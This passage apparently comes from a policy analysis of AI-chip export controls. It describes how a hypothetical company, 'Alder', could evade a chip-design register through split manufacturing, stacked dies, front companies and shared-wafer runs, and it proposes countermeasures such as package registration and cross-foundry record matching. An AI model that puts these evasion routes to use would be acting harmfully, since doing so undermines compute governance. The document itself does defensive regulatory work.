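The survey reports that test chips made from split designs had almost no faults and lost about 5 percent of their performance. *Obfuscating the Interconnects* (Patnaik, Ashraf and colleagues, 2020) mentions a 130-nanometre demonstration by IBM and GlobalFoundries and a 28-nanometre one that Samsung divided between Austin and South Korea. Samsung controlled both sites, and 28 nanometres is several generations behind Westmark's process. Two rival foundries would also have to cooperate on a product that neither could finish alone, and the survey says such partners are not easy to find.

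### What the first fab can work out

Design software tends to place connected gates close together, which saves area and time. The first fab can therefore guess many of the missing connections by matching nearby loose ends. In *Attacking Split Manufacturing from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2020), Li, Knechtel and colleagues trained a neural network to make these guesses. The network uses the distance between loose ends, the electrical load a gate can drive and pictures of the nearby wiring. Since each gate input has only one source, the network ranks the possible sources and picks the most likely one.

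They measure success by the correct connection rate,

CCR = Σ*c*<sub>i</sub>*x*<sub>i</sub> / Σ*c*<sub>i</sub>,

where *c*<sub>i</sub> is the number of inputs on the *i*th piece of broken wiring, and *x*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the attacker finds the right source and 0 otherwise. On a set of small circuits from 1985, the network's accuracy was 1.21 times that of an earlier attack when the split came at the first metal layer, and 1.12 times when it came at the third. It also took less than 1 percent of the time.

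Results on larger circuits are weaker. Li and colleagues describe an earlier study of industrial designs split at the fourth metal layer, where the best program left hundreds or thousands of candidates for each broken connection. The survey found that some researchers claimed near-perfect recovery and others only marginal success. Patnaik and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody had yet recovered every missing wire of a large industrial design.

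Designers can make the guesses harder by adding decoy wires and vias. In tests by Patnaik and colleagues, the decoys reduced the number of correct guesses by a factor of about 7.5. Protecting the whole chip with decoys increased its area by 33 percent and its power use by 25 percent, and reduced its performance by 19 percent.

However, Westmark's layers contain every transistor, so even without the missing wires the verifier can measure the die, count the transistors and see how much memory it has. Split manufacturing is therefore a poor way to hide an accelerator's size. It is much better at hiding what the circuit does, so the verifier could not confirm that a required security block was connected or that nothing bypassed it.

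Unfinished wafers leaving Westmark would also stand out, because a fab normally completes the wiring itself. The register should require one declaration that covers every layer and names both fabs. If the second fab refused to take part, the verifier could rate the die as if all its arithmetic units worked, as it would for a chip with disconnected multipliers.

### Splitting the gates between stacked dies

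Alder could hide more by dividing the gates themselves between two dies and stacking the dies face to face. *Best of Both Worlds* (Patnaik, Ashraf and colleagues, 2018) tested this as a protection against untrusted foundries. The first test paired a 45-nanometre foundry with an older 180-nanometre one. The same circuit takes about 12 times as much area on the older process, so only about 8 percent of the gates could move there before the two dies became badly mismatched in size.

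Using the same process for both dies removes that limit. A designer can then assign gates to either die almost at random, with a very large number of connections between the dies. Patnaik and colleagues knew of no general method for reconstructing a circuit from one die when both gates and wires are missing.

Splitting a design across two stacked dies would defeat some of the checks in the sealed room. If half of each multiplier were on the other die, software that searched one layout for multipliers might find none. The transistor count would still be correct for each die, and the dense field of contacts on the die's face would show that part of the design was missing. Such contacts will soon be more common, though. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to stack logic dies in its Feynman processors in 2028 and Huawei to do so in its Ascend line in 2030.

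### Several companies, several foundries and shared wafers

Alder could also have three front companies register one Petrel die each. If the layouts were identical, the similarity search in the sealed room would link them, but only if the register's rules required that search for such small dies. Alder could avoid a match by sending each die to a different foundry, but it would then have to redraw the layout for each process and buy several mask sets, which can cost $10 million or more each. Using front companies would also add risk, because their owners and shipments could be traced and someone at one of them might talk.

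Hiding a small die is cheaper on a shared wafer, where each customer gets a few hundred dies. The Semiconductor Industry Association argued in its comments to BIS that these dies pose little risk of ending up in a more powerful chip, partly because each die's transistor count is fixed once the foundry cuts up the wafer. The count is fixed, but that doesn't limit how many dies a customer can join together.

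Under the association's proposed cutoff of 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per run, Alder could build 200 Petrels from 600 dies. That is equivalent to about 85 H100s, more than five times the MIRI draft's threshold. The 10-wafer limit could allow nearly 2,000 dies, since each wafer has room for about 65 full exposures and each exposure could include three Petrel dies.

Mass production would still be impractical. To match the 45,000 H100-equivalents that Tern's foundry line produces each month, Alder would need about 530 allotments of 600 dies every month. Shared wafers are more useful for testing a forbidden design or equipping one small cluster. A register should give each design on the mask its own number and add up each customer's dies across all runs, so that booking a second run doesn't restart the count.

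### Asking about the rest of the chip

The easiest remedy is to add a field to the form where Alder must list every die it plans to join to 418-1-0 and the largest number of copies in one package. If Alder wrote "none", a package with three copies would prove the form false. Without this field, Alder could hide the plan without lying.

Some designers could not list at tape-out every combination of dies in which theirs will be used. AMD, for example, has put one or two copies of a processor die in desktop chips and up to twelve copies of the same die in server chips. A company might also sell dies to customers who choose which other dies to join them with. The designer should therefore be able to file an amendment, but the main duty has to fall on whoever joins the dies.

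That company would register the package before production and list the number of each die in it. Petrel's entry would show three copies of 418-1-0, 36 billion transistors and a combined score of 6,720. The verifier could then compare the packager's records with the foundry's. If Westmark ships 30,000 working dies and the packager reports 10,000 finished packages with one die each, the other 20,000 dies need an explanation. Inspectors could check a few packages with X-rays, because counting dies requires much less detail than reading their circuits.

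This accounting has to include broken dies and dies still in storage, and a dishonest packager could overstate the number of either. The verifier could ask to see the broken dies, as it would with scrapped wafers. It would also need to track single-die packages for a while if someone could open them and reuse the dies.

### Putting the foundries' records together

If two foundries make the parts, neither can see the whole processor. BIS notes that contracts can forbid a foundry from analysing a customer's design file, and that performance can be hard to judge from the file anyway. A verifier that receives filings from both foundries could compare customers, packagers and delivery addresses without showing either foundry the other's records.

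BIS already collects a small part of the information this would take. Foundries' quarterly reports on authorized designers give the designer, product names and quantities of chips that are, or are presumed to be, controlled. BIS made the foundries report because there are few foundries and many designers. An official could use the reports to add up one designer's orders across several foundries, but they omit approved designers and chips for which the presumption has been overcome. They would therefore leave out Petrel's small dies, which the verifier needs to see.

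The verifier could also compare the contacts on different dies. Two dies that meet face to face need contacts in mirror-image positions, so software in the sealed room could search registered layouts for a matching partner. A match between thousands of irregularly placed contacts would be strong evidence that the dies were designed to be joined. A match would mean little if both designers had followed a published standard, because any two such dies might fit together. The search would also miss a partner made at a foundry outside the register.

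### Telling a hidden partner from an ordinary one

A die-to-die interface suggests that a design has a partner die, even if none appears in the register. On a die meant for an interposer, the interface usually takes up a strip along one edge, with many small, closely spaced contacts. The Semiconductor Industry Association accepted that such links matter when it proposed an exemption for small chips and offered to exclude chips that have them.

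The interface alone is weak evidence that a design has been split, because ordinary accelerators also connect several dies. Nvidia's Blackwell joins two large logic dies and eight stacks of memory, and Rubin moves its input and output circuits onto separate dies. Epoch AI reports that TSMC plans packages 14 times the size of the largest printable die by 2028, up from 5.5 times in 2026. Even an accelerator with a single logic die needs a wide interface to its memory. Software could recognise the standard memory interfaces, but a company with its own memory supplier may not use one. Epoch AI suggests that this could be the case for one version of the Ascend 950.

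Suppose designers register 200 large designs in a year. Of these, 120 have a die-to-die interface, and two of those 120 conceal a forbidden combination. Flagging every design with an interface would produce 118 false alarms. If package registrations explained 112 of the interfaces, the verifier would have only eight designs to examine, including the two real cases. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the interface search is practical only alongside a register of packages.

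For the unexplained cases, the verifier could rate a die as though Alder had joined it to as many copies as its interfaces allow. Petrel's die would then count as at least three dies, with a score of 6,720, until Alder registered a smaller package. A weak processor die could stay below the limit even in groups of twelve, so its designer would not have to prove anything. The rule would not catch three Petrel packages on a circuit board, because ordinary network connections can link them. The verifier would have to find those by counting the chips in each data centre.
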